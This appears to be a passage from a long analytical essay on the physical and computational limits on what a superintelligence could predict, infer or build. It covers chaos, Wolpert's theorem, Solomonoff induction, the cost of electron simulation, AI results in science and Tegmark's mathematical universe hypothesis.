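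Researchers have begun to study whether similar methods could divert storms. One proposed technique runs many slightly different forecasts and calculates a helpful push from the difference between the best and worst outcomes. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) presents the first application of such a technique to a simulated tropical cyclone. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) reports that tiny, well-timed pushes can alter the behaviour of a very simple weather-like model. But that model does not include the physics of cloud seeding or laser heating, so the result does not show whether anyone could deliver such pushes to a real storm.

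### Wolpert's proof that no predictor can be right about everything

Chaos limits forecasters who know the present imperfectly. The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that would apply even to a forecaster with perfect knowledge in a deterministic universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a very short proof.

Let u be an entire history of the universe. A predictor inside that universe has a setup, X(u), which includes the question someone asks it, and an answer, Y(u), which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Both depend on u because the predictor is part of the universe. Wolpert counts the predictor as able to infer a quantity Γ(u) if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees that Y(u) correctly answers whether Γ(u) = γ.

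Now let Γ be the predictor's own answer, Y. One possible value is −1, so some setup must guarantee a correct answer to "Is Y(u) equal to −1?" This requires:

Y(u) = +1 exactly when Y(u) = −1

No history can satisfy that condition. In a simplified version, someone asks the predictor, "Will you answer no to this question?", and both yes and no are wrong answers.

The same trick works for a question that appears to be about the future. Suppose the predictor must answer at 11 o'clock, and let V′ be the set of states the universe can be in at noon if the predictor answers yes. In a deterministic universe, asking "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?" amounts to asking whether the predictor will fail to answer yes.

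The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. It would hold in a finite universe, and even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Adding a second predictor to handle the question the first can't answer correctly doesn't help, because the pair form a new predictor, which also has a question it can't answer correctly.

Wolpert also considers two predictors, Bob and Alice, whose setups are independent of each other. Someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they cannot both be right.

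Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* extends the limit on prediction to control, showing that no device can infallibly bring about whatever outcome someone specifies. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) emphasizes that such results do not depend on the particular laws of physics, so they would apply even if computation alone could reshape physical reality.

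The theorem rules out omniscience, but it is a weak limit in practice. It shows that every predictor has at least one question it cannot reliably answer, and nobody would normally need to ask the question used in the proof. A predictor could still be right about every eclipse and earthquake. A prediction can also be correct even if it affects the outcome. For example, a navigation app could correctly predict a 30-minute journey by allowing for the drivers who will change their route when they see the prediction.

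### Computational irreducibility

Even if a perfect forecast is possible, computing it might take as long as the event itself. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than following every step would take. Many processes are reducible. For example, a formula can give the position of a frictionless pendulum a million swings from now without calculating the swings in between.

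Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. A cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of that colour otherwise. If the first row has a single black cell, that cell's successive colours look random, and Wolfram found no quicker way to get the millionth colour than working through the earlier rows.

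Some complicated-looking patterns can still be predicted without simulating every step. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This rule also turns a disordered row into a disordered-looking pattern, but a cell's colour 1,024 steps later depends only on the current colours of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right. Comparing those two cells replaces 1,024 rounds of updates.

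Mathematicians have proved a general version of Wolfram's idea. No single program can predict what every other program will do by any given step t while always taking far fewer than t steps itself. If one could, another program could use it to get the prediction about itself early and then do the opposite, as in the halting problem. The same reasoning applies to any physical system that can run arbitrary programs efficiently. Even simple rules can run arbitrary programs, as Matthew Cook proved for another of Wolfram's rules, Rule 110.

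The theorem about programs does not establish that any particular process is irreducible, since a method that fails on some programs may work on many others. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth colour in Rule 30's central column takes at least about n steps, so at that time irreducibility had not been proved even for his favourite example. He also conjectures that almost every process that isn't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations, but the theorem does not show that storms or economies lack shortcuts.

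Even if a process is truly irreducible, a superintelligence could sometimes predict it. Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but a fast computer can still run through the steps of a slow process before the process does. A forecaster may also need only part of the answer. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible processes, including Rule 110, become predictable in a coarser description that ignores small-scale detail. Engineers use this kind of description to calculate, without tracking individual atoms, whether a bridge will stand.

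## How far reasoning can replace experiment

Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand because people worked out the laws of mechanics and measured the strength of steel over centuries of experiments. A superintelligence might have needed far fewer. If it could infer physics from very little data, it could also carry out ambitious plans with very little testing.

### Three frames of a falling apple

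The best-known version of this idea is in Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Its people are much cleverer on average than we are. The stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits form a picture, and ten years later a second picture arrives, like the next frame of a video. From the first few frames, scientists work out that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space and find equations for how the objects move. To avoid fooling themselves, they show new students an eighth of a picture and check how well the students' models predict the rest.

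Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to our own physics. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might rank Newton's theory higher. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, because two give only a single speed. He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but argues that humans come nowhere near this limit.

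In a detailed 2023 reply, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, for example, the shift in its markings would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. But later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones have shown, so the 2,001st adds almost nothing.

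The frames also contain no sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal's estimate of the movement is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The webcam would show both apples accelerating downwards at the same rate and not towards each other. To explain this by Newton's law of gravitation, the superintelligence would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

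At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the sample pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

The spaceship explanation gives Yudkowsky some support. Einstein began developing general relativity from the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. But he also relied on special relativity, which grew out of decades of experiments on light and electricity, and nothing in three frames of an apple suggests that light has the same speed for every observer. A superintelligence might well write down the equations of general relativity as one possibility among many, but it would have no good reason to favor them over the others.

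### What Solomonoff's theory guarantees

Yudkowsky's claim about the limit is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method assumes that some program generates the data, one bit at a time. It gives every possible program a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then discards programs whose output disagrees with the data so far and predicts the next bit by combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

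Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, with programs written so that none is the beginning of another. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, so after m mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. But the shortest correct program never drops out, so at least 2⁻ᴷ is always left. Therefore:

m ≤ K

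If a 10,000-bit program generates a video, the method makes at most 10,000 mistakes, however long the video runs. A similar result holds when the world involves chance. If qₜ is the true probability that bit t is a 1, pₜ is the method's estimate, and K is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities, then:

Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ ½ K ln 2

The left side is the expected total of the squared errors over all time. Since this total is finite, the errors must eventually become negligible.

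The theorem supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because K must cover everything in the video, including every blemish on the apple and the noise in the camera's sensor. A small webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits each, contains 7.4 million bits, and defenders of his claim point out that general relativity takes only a few thousand bits to write down. But many of the 7.4 million bits describe details like the blemishes and noise, and contain no information about gravity.

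The theorem also limits mistakes about the data, which are different from mistakes about the laws. Two programs keep the same relative weights for as long as they predict the same pixels. If a program with a constant downward pull is 1,000 bits shorter than one with general relativity and an unseen planet, it will have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight until the data distinguish them. Solomonoff induction has general relativity "under consideration" from the start in the trivial sense that it considers every program.

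A webcam video of a falling apple could not distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's. If we fit both to the same local strength of gravity, their predictions for a one-metre fall differ by roughly 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton, while one pixel covers about a millimetre. Physicists separated the theories by looking where they disagree more, such as in Mercury's orbit, which turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers needed many decades of telescope records to detect this difference.

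Experimenters can also create a situation in which rival laws give different predictions. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by hanging two of them from a fine wire, placing much heavier ones nearby and shielding everything from draughts. Once someone has isolated the right variables like this, finding the formula can be comparatively easy. Deccan Herald reports that Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a physics textbook, and their AI system recovered all 100 equations from the data.

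Finally, nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because that would require determining which programs will produce another bit, and the halting problem rules out a general method for doing so. Genewein and colleagues note that computable approximations improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for modest gains.

### Why exact chemistry is out of reach

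A real superintelligence could read about general relativity in a textbook, but it would still have to apply the laws of physics to whatever it wanted to build. The behaviour of ordinary materials follows almost entirely from the Schrödinger equation. Its solution, the wavefunction, gives the probability of every possible arrangement of the electrons.

Because electrons repel one another, a computer can't work out where each one is likely to be without considering all the others. Suppose it divides space into K points in each of three directions. A single electron then has K³ possible positions. For N electrons, the number of possible arrangements is:

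K³ × K³ × … × K³ = K³ᴺ

A wavefunction needs a separate number for each possible arrangement of the electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. On a grid with only ten points in each direction, their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers. With two more electrons it would take 10⁹⁰, about the number of bits that Lloyd estimated all the matter in the observable universe could store. A quantum computer could represent such a wavefunction with far fewer quantum bits, but some problems of this kind are probably hard even for quantum computers.

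Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only K³ numbers however many electrons there are. In principle the density determines the lowest possible energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for part of that energy, so chemists have to approximate it.

The loss of accuracy can be large. A material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, helps determine the colour of an LED and how well a solar cell works. The simplest approximation often gives less than half the true gap. A better method, called GW, has typical errors of a few per cent, but it was off by 8 per cent for diamond in one well-known comparison. Its computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, while the simple method's grows as the third. If the simple method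 takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the simple method takes about two years and GW takes about 19,000 years.

titotal concludes that there are things even the greatest intelligence cannot do without the right observations and equipment. Designing a molecular machine is a plausible example. The designer has to predict the shape of each part, its electrical properties and its effect on every other part, and errors in one calculation carry over into the next. Real materials also differ from ideal ones. Nobody could calculate the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without knowing what impurities it contains. So the designer would probably have to build something, see how it fails and try again. This takes time, and if the project is secret, it gives other people more chances to notice.

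### Shortcuts that a computer can learn

Protein folding used to look like a similar case. Even simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Yet in a 2020 contest, AlphaFold typically predicted the path of a protein's chain to within about the width of an atom.

AlphaFold succeeded because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. A system that learns the patterns in those proteins can ignore the far larger number of chains that would never fold into a stable shape. Genewein and colleagues note that the limits from complexity theory in general often apply to the worst case, and that approximate solutions can work well in practice. Some claims of hardness are also unproved. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that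 a standard class of logic puzzles takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the AI results of 2026.

Machine learning has begun to improve calculations of how electrons behave too. In 2025 a Microsoft team trained a neural network to approximate the part of the energy in density functional theory whose exact form is unknown. For small molecules, it predicted the energy needed to separate all the atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of chemical accuracy.

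These successes are a good reason to distrust arguments that a superintelligence could never design something because the exact calculation would take too long, but they don't show that it could do without experiments. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. The Microsoft network learned from calculations that take so much computing power that they are only feasible for small molecules.

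### What AI has worked out by reasoning

AI is already very good at theoretical calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, able to search the web and write and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it got 46, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature. Each system attempted the set only once per condition, so small differences between scores mean little.

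The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that Astra was right and their own solutions contained subtle errors. Faulty marking seems to be common in this area. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, the best models scored close to the maximum.

The one problem that Astra and every other system failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky's superintelligence does with the apple, since both require working backwards from data to a law. But a single question is weak evidence, especially as Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording.

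All 50 problems apply known techniques to known theories. Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, and that they lack physicists' taste in choosing problems. The remark about taste is based on their own experience, not a measurement. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, also warns that research-level difficulty alone does not test the ability to extend a theory. AI can find new results within an existing theory. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for certain collisions of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, and another OpenAI model then proved it. Physicists had long assumed that the quantity the formula describes was zero.

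Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic. According to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns when a random network first becomes connected over unlimited distances. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

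Pure reasoning works best in mathematics, because a proof needs no physical evidence. An AI can propose a step, check it and try another as fast as its computer allows. In physics, a valid derivation can still reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false law.

### The Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of whether AI can invent a theory. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a version in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Cheng Qian (2026), on the Chinese site QbitAI, reports a cutoff of 1901 and a target of Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests having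 an expert committee choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one. The system would receive all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing from after it.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to answer as if it were in the past does not reliably remove that knowledge. Training a new model on old text avoids this problem, but there is much less old text, and modern editions of it can contain later facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by testing models on thousands of dated historical events. If a model can give information about events after its cutoff, later text must have got into its training data.

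Early attempts have been small. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900. When its developer gave it puzzling experimental results from the period, it once concluded that light must come in separate pieces, as Einstein did in 1905, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

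Researchers disagree about what a larger model would do. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by looking for patterns, and that he instead made a creative leap to new axioms, a step language models have no mechanism for. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Yudkowsky would reply that mathematicians would have invented calculus even if they had never seen a ball accelerate. That is plausible, but calculus alone does not show which equations describe the world.

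A system that passed the test would show that AI can make the kind of leap Zahavy describes. It would also suggest that today's scientific records support important theories that nobody has noticed. It would not show that a superintelligence can do without experiments, because the records of 1911 already included Mercury's orbit, precise measurements of the speed of light and careful comparisons of how different materials fall.

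### AI designs that laboratories have tested

In biology and materials science, researchers can measure how often an AI's designs work by making and testing them. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported using its AI model Chai-2 to design antibodies for 52 target proteins, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16 per cent of the designs attached to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one success. Earlier computational methods typically succeeded less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Reasoning replaced many experiments here, because one small round of tests was enough where researchers would otherwise have screened thousands of candidates. But about five in six designs still failed, and nobody could tell which ones without testing them.

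Medicines face a harder test, because a drug can attach to its target protein and still not help patients. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That rate is well above the industry average. Only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, which is close to the average. Both samples are small.

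One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The project produced a candidate molecule in about 18 months. Laboratory and human tests took about four more years, and larger trials still have to confirm the benefit.

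Robots can speed up the testing itself, but someone, or some program, still has to interpret the results correctly. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In many cases, its software had mistaken a known compound with randomly mixed atoms for a new one with an orderly arrangement.

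### What more intelligence cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more achieves little if there are no spare planes. He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world may be too slow, since cells can only grow so fast and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. The data may not exist, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The other three factors are chaotic or very complex systems, constraints from humans (such as laws and people's habits), and the laws of physics.

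Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these obstacles eventually. For example, a superintelligence might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, design a better particle accelerator, or help improve the rules for clinical trials. Amodei argues that a few new techniques, about one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. Enough talented researchers, human or artificial, might make such discoveries ten times as fast.

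Some critics think this is too cautious, and doubt that anyone can be confident that a mind far beyond ours would find no faster way round a particular obstacle. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues the opposite, that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will slow progress more than Amodei expects. The evidence from drug trials fits Amodei's view fairly well, since AI has greatly shortened the design stage but the trials still take years. Amodei's ways round the obstacles all involve new equipment, experiments or rules. They would strengthen the guided claim, but none of them changes anything by computation alone.

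Genewein and colleagues' list of limits overlaps with Amodei's on physical laws, missing information and the pace of the outside world. They add that moving matter takes time and energy even when the result is possible, and they include limits from complexity theory and logic, such as the halting problem. They leave out legal constraints as beyond the scope of their report.

They use the term "embodied bottleneck" for the need to check new physical laws against the world. If progress in AI came to depend on such discoveries, waiting for experiments would slow that progress too.

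Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of limits does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Landauer's limit, for instance, does not settle how many bits a brain simulation would have to erase, or whether anyone could measure a brain well enough to start one.

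## Tegmark's argument that reality is a mathematical structure

A superintelligence that has to act on the world from inside it faces limits on energy, prediction and experiment. Premise 1 of the argument for control by computation is that physical reality is fundamentally mathematics or computation. This seems to offer a way around those limits, because computers handle mathematics directly. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the most detailed case for the mathematical version of this premise, building on a very old idea.

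### From the Pythagoreans to Wigner

Pythagoras wrote nothing. Philolaus (c. 470–385 BC) was probably the first of his followers to publish a book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philolaus* (2003). His main example came from music. The octave corresponds to the ratio 2:1, the fifth to 3:2 and the fourth to 4:3. Going up a fifth and then a fourth makes an octave because 3/2 × 4/3 = 2. He concluded that "all things that are known have number".

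Aristotle attributed a stronger claim to the Pythagoreans, that things *are* numbers. Scholars disagree about whether this fairly describes Philolaus's view. In his surviving fragments, things consist of "unlimiteds", such as fire, and "limiters", such as shapes. These fit together in numerical proportions, and people understand a thing by grasping its numbers. So the move from "mathematics describes the world" to "the world is mathematics" may date back to Aristotle.

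Galileo wrote in 1623 that the universe is a "grand book" written in the language of mathematics, with triangles and circles for letters. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, explains that Galileo was attacking an opponent who relied on the opinions of famous authors. The popular version, in which God wrote the universe in mathematics, is a paraphrase, and the earliest example Molinsky has found is in a 1959 Disney cartoon. Galileo's metaphor concerns how to read the universe and doesn't imply that the universe is made of mathematics.

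The modern puzzle dates from the physicist Eugene Wigner's 1960 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, which described the usefulness of mathematics in science as "bordering on the mysterious". Mathematicians develop many advanced concepts because they are beautiful and allow clever arguments. Physicists then find they need the same concepts, and the resulting laws are often far more accurate than the data that suggested them. For example, nothing in ordinary experience suggests complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but quantum mechanics can hardly do without them.

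Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4 per cent, but it turned out to be accurate to within less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Wigner found the history of quantum mechanics even more striking. In 1925 Max Born noticed that Werner Heisenberg's new rules for calculating the behaviour of atoms matched the rules for matrices, grids of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. The matrix theory gave the right results for hydrogen, but this was not surprising, because Heisenberg had drawn his rules partly from an older theory of hydrogen. His original rules made no sense for helium, which has two electrons, yet the matrix theory eventually gave helium's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million.

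Wigner called the fit between mathematics and physics a "wonderful gift" that we do not understand, but he didn't conclude that the world is mathematical. He noted that the laws of physics cover only a small part of what we know. They predict how a planet will move from its current position, but don't explain why the planet exists. He also warned that a false theory can be very accurate. The free-electron theory of metals, which physicists considered a crude approximation, explained many properties of solids better than the theory they believed.

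### The steps of the derivation

Tegmark thinks the fit exists because the world is a mathematical structure. He derives this from the External Reality Hypothesis, the premise that a physical reality exists completely independent of humans. In his summary, a complete theory of such a reality must be free of human "baggage", and anything with a baggage-free description is a mathematical structure.

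| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. A physical reality exists completely independent of humans. | Premise |
| 2. That reality has a complete description. | Added premise |
| 3. A complete description contains no human baggage. | Inference from step 1 |
| 4. A description without baggage specifies only abstract elements and the relations between them, and so specifies a mathematical structure. | Definition |
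| 5. Isomorphic structures are the same structure. | Definition |
| 6. Physical reality is isomorphic to the structure in its complete description. | Added premise |
| 7. Physical reality is a mathematical structure. | Inference from steps 5 and 6 |

Most scientists take an independent reality for granted, but some physicists and philosophers reject it. Tegmark mentions supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, some of whom hold that there is no reality without observation. The dispute continues in *Realism about the external world*, a joint paper in which McQueen and Müller (2026) take opposite sides. One believes in an external physical world, and the other believes that reality consists of first-person states from which shared physical worlds emerge.

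An independent reality might also have no complete description. Physicists could go on finding deeper theories forever, each of them an approximation. *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) gives a parallel argument with an explicit condition: if a final theory exists and has a mathematical form, then the world is identical to one of its solutions. Two of Tegmark's collaborators doubted this condition in a three-way debate with him, *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005). Mark Alford doubts that any framework in physics will ever capture all of reality. Piet Hut thinks a future physics might come arbitrarily close, but perhaps not in mathematical form.

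Tegmark uses the word "baggage" for the parts of a theory that depend on human concepts. In a quantum mechanics textbook, the baggage includes the English sentences about "observation" and "particles" that accompany the equations. Tegmark argues that if reality doesn't depend on humans, a complete description of it must make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that have none of our concepts. Medicine has much more baggage than fundamental physics, which is mostly equations. Tegmark's extreme example is the Norse myth in which a giant tree supports the Earth. This is all baggage until someone defines "tree", perhaps as an arrangement of atoms, and then defines the atoms as states of a quantum field.

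Removing baggage from a description can remove much of its content. Tegmark considers the sentence "God created Adam and Eve". Without the ordinary meanings of its words, it states only that there are three elements and a relation from one of them to each of the other two. The same statement would fit a potter and two pots. Keeping the difference requires adding elements and relations that encode it. Inferring a baggage-free description from an independent reality therefore requires assuming that relations can encode everything real.

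Tegmark acknowledges that his argument also requires a broad enough definition of a mathematical structure. *On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe, and Pure Set Theory* (2025) points out that mathematicians have more than one definition. A structure might be a pure set, meaning a set whose members are sets, whose members are also sets, and so on. It might instead be any object or mapping in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the mappings between them. Each definition makes Tegmark's hypothesis a different claim about the world.

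### One structure in three notations

Tegmark explains the definitions with the group of two elements, one of the simplest structures in mathematics. Here it is in three notations:

| With numbers | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | odd and odd make even |

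To show that the first two columns are isomorphic, we need a one-to-one matching, f, that preserves every relation:

f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y)

Let f(0) = e and f(1) = a. For the bottom row, f(1 + 1) = f(0) = e and f(1) × f(1) = a × a = e, so the two sides agree. The other three rows work in the same way. The opposite matching, with f(0) = a and f(1) = e, fails because f(0 + 0) = a but f(0) × f(0) = e. The two elements therefore differ even without their names, because only one of them leaves every element unchanged when combined with it.

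A computer can store the structure as the number 11220000110. The first four digits record that there is one set (1) and one relation (1), that the set has two elements (2), and that the relation takes two inputs (2). The next three digits (000) show which set the inputs and output belong to, and the last four (0110) are the results in the table. Changing one digit gives 11220001110, which encodes a different structure, the Boolean algebra of "true" and "false" on which digital logic depends.

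Mathematicians would generally agree that the three columns describe one group, just as "4", "IV" and "four" name one number. The physical case is less clear. Someone can flip a light switch or leave it alone. Flipping it twice is the same as leaving it alone, so the two actions follow the rules in the table. But the switch is made of plastic and copper, which the two-element group leaves out. Tegmark would reply that a complete description of the switch would include the plastic and copper, as a vast number of further relations.

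The main dispute is whether that description would leave anything out. Tegmark thinks it wouldn't, because any property outside the structure would have no observable effects. If he is right, reality is isomorphic to the structure in its complete description, and by his definition the two are identical. But the definition of isomorphism doesn't establish that reality has no further properties, so step 6 is an added premise.

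### The bird's view and the frog's view

A structure of abstract relations looks nothing like a world with coloured objects and passing time. Tegmark explains the difference by distinguishing two views of the structure. A mathematician studying it from outside sees it all at once, like a bird above a landscape, while an observer who is part of it sees it from inside, like a frog in the grass.

Suppose a world consists of particles that move according to Newton's laws. If the frog sees a particle moving at constant velocity, the bird, who sees all of space and time together, sees the particle's whole history as a straight line, like a strand of uncooked spaghetti. Two particles in orbit around each other appear to the bird as two strands twisted into a double helix. The frog itself is a thick bundle of strands, whose complicated pattern corresponds to particles that store and process information.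 At each point along the bundle, the pattern includes traces of earlier points, and Tegmark thinks the frog experiences this sequence as the passage of time.

Time has to be part of the structure because a mathematical structure can't change, just as the number 7 can't become even. If history were a film, the structure would correspond to the whole recording rather than the current frame. Physicists usually combine general laws with facts about how things began, which, as Wigner emphasized, the laws don't determine. Under the hypothesis, the complete structure covers all of history, so it already contains these facts and leaves no room for a separate starting state.

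The hypothesis would be hard to test unless someone could work out what an observer inside a mathematical structure would see (the frog's view) from a description of the structure as a whole (the bird's view). Tegmark regards this as one of the most important problems in physics and doesn't claim to have solved it. He proposes looking first for symmetries, which are ways of rearranging a structure's elements that preserve every relation between them. An observer inside the structure could not tell the rearranged version from the original. Studying symmetries can rule out some structures as descriptions of our world. For example, three-dimensional space in its usual textbook form has a special point, the origin, where all coordinates are zero. Physical space appears to have no special point, so the textbook version has too much structure to match it.

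In *Physics from scratch*, Bernal, Sánchez and Soler Gil (2008) took this approach further. They started with a four-dimensional mathematical space with sets of coordinates at each point, and required a symmetry between any two of these coordinate systems. In physical terms, two observers must each measure the same rate for the other's clock, and a similar condition must hold for lengths. Only four types of spacetime satisfy these conditions. One is the type used in general relativity, another generalizes Newton's, a third treats time much like a direction in space, and the fourth has no counterpart in classical physics.

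Impressively, a small amount of symmetry excludes many possibilities. But Bernal and colleagues found the physical meaning of their structures by comparing them with theories they already knew, so they didn't derive the frog's view from the mathematics alone. They also reject fully identifying reality with mathematics, partly because a structure in which nothing changes seems to leave our experience of "now" unexplained.

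### Why every structure would exist

Tegmark sorts parallel universes into four levels. Level I consists of regions of space so distant that their light has not reached us. They have the same laws as ours but different arrangements of matter. In Level II, regions can also have different particles or physical constants. Level III consists of the branches in Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. These three levels could all belong to a single mathematical structure. Level IV contains every other mathematical structure too, each with its own fundamental equations.

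His argument for Level IV starts from a question asked by the physicist John Wheeler: if we found the final equations of physics, why would those equations hold and not others? Tegmark thinks it would be odd if some mathematical structures existed physically and the rest did not. A structure has no properties apart from its relations, so nothing more could be added to make it real. Stephen Hawking asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. Tegmark replies that nothing needs to, because a structure that contains observers is already a universe from their point of view.

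The Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, as Tegmark first states it, concerns only our own world, so he goes a little too far when he writes that Level IV is "not optional" for anyone who accepts it. To reach all the other worlds, he also needs the claim that every mathematical structure exists independently of anyone who studies it, a view he calls a form of radical Platonism. In Hut and colleagues' debate, Alford objects that mathematics feels as if it is "out there" much as grammar does. A native speaker stumbles over an ungrammatical sentence, but that doesn't show that the rules of English exist apart from English speakers.

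Tegmark argues that Level IV is simple in the sense that it takes little information to describe. Specifying a particular number with a million random digits takes about a million digits, whereas a very short program can list all the whole numbers. Similarly, a full description of the universe we observe might take 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Tegmark guesses that the Level I multiverse would take about 1,000 bits, mostly to specify 32 physical constants, and Level II perhaps 100. Level IV would take none, because it includes everything and leaves nothing to specify. The missing bits would instead specify our location in the multiverse. The theory may be more elegant, but anyone trying to predict what we observe would still have to find that location.

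Level IV excludes many imaginable worlds because they correspond to no well-defined structure. Tegmark also considers restricting Level IV to computable structures. The elements of separate Level IV worlds have no relations to one another, so an observer in one world could never detect another.

### The evidence that Tegmark offers

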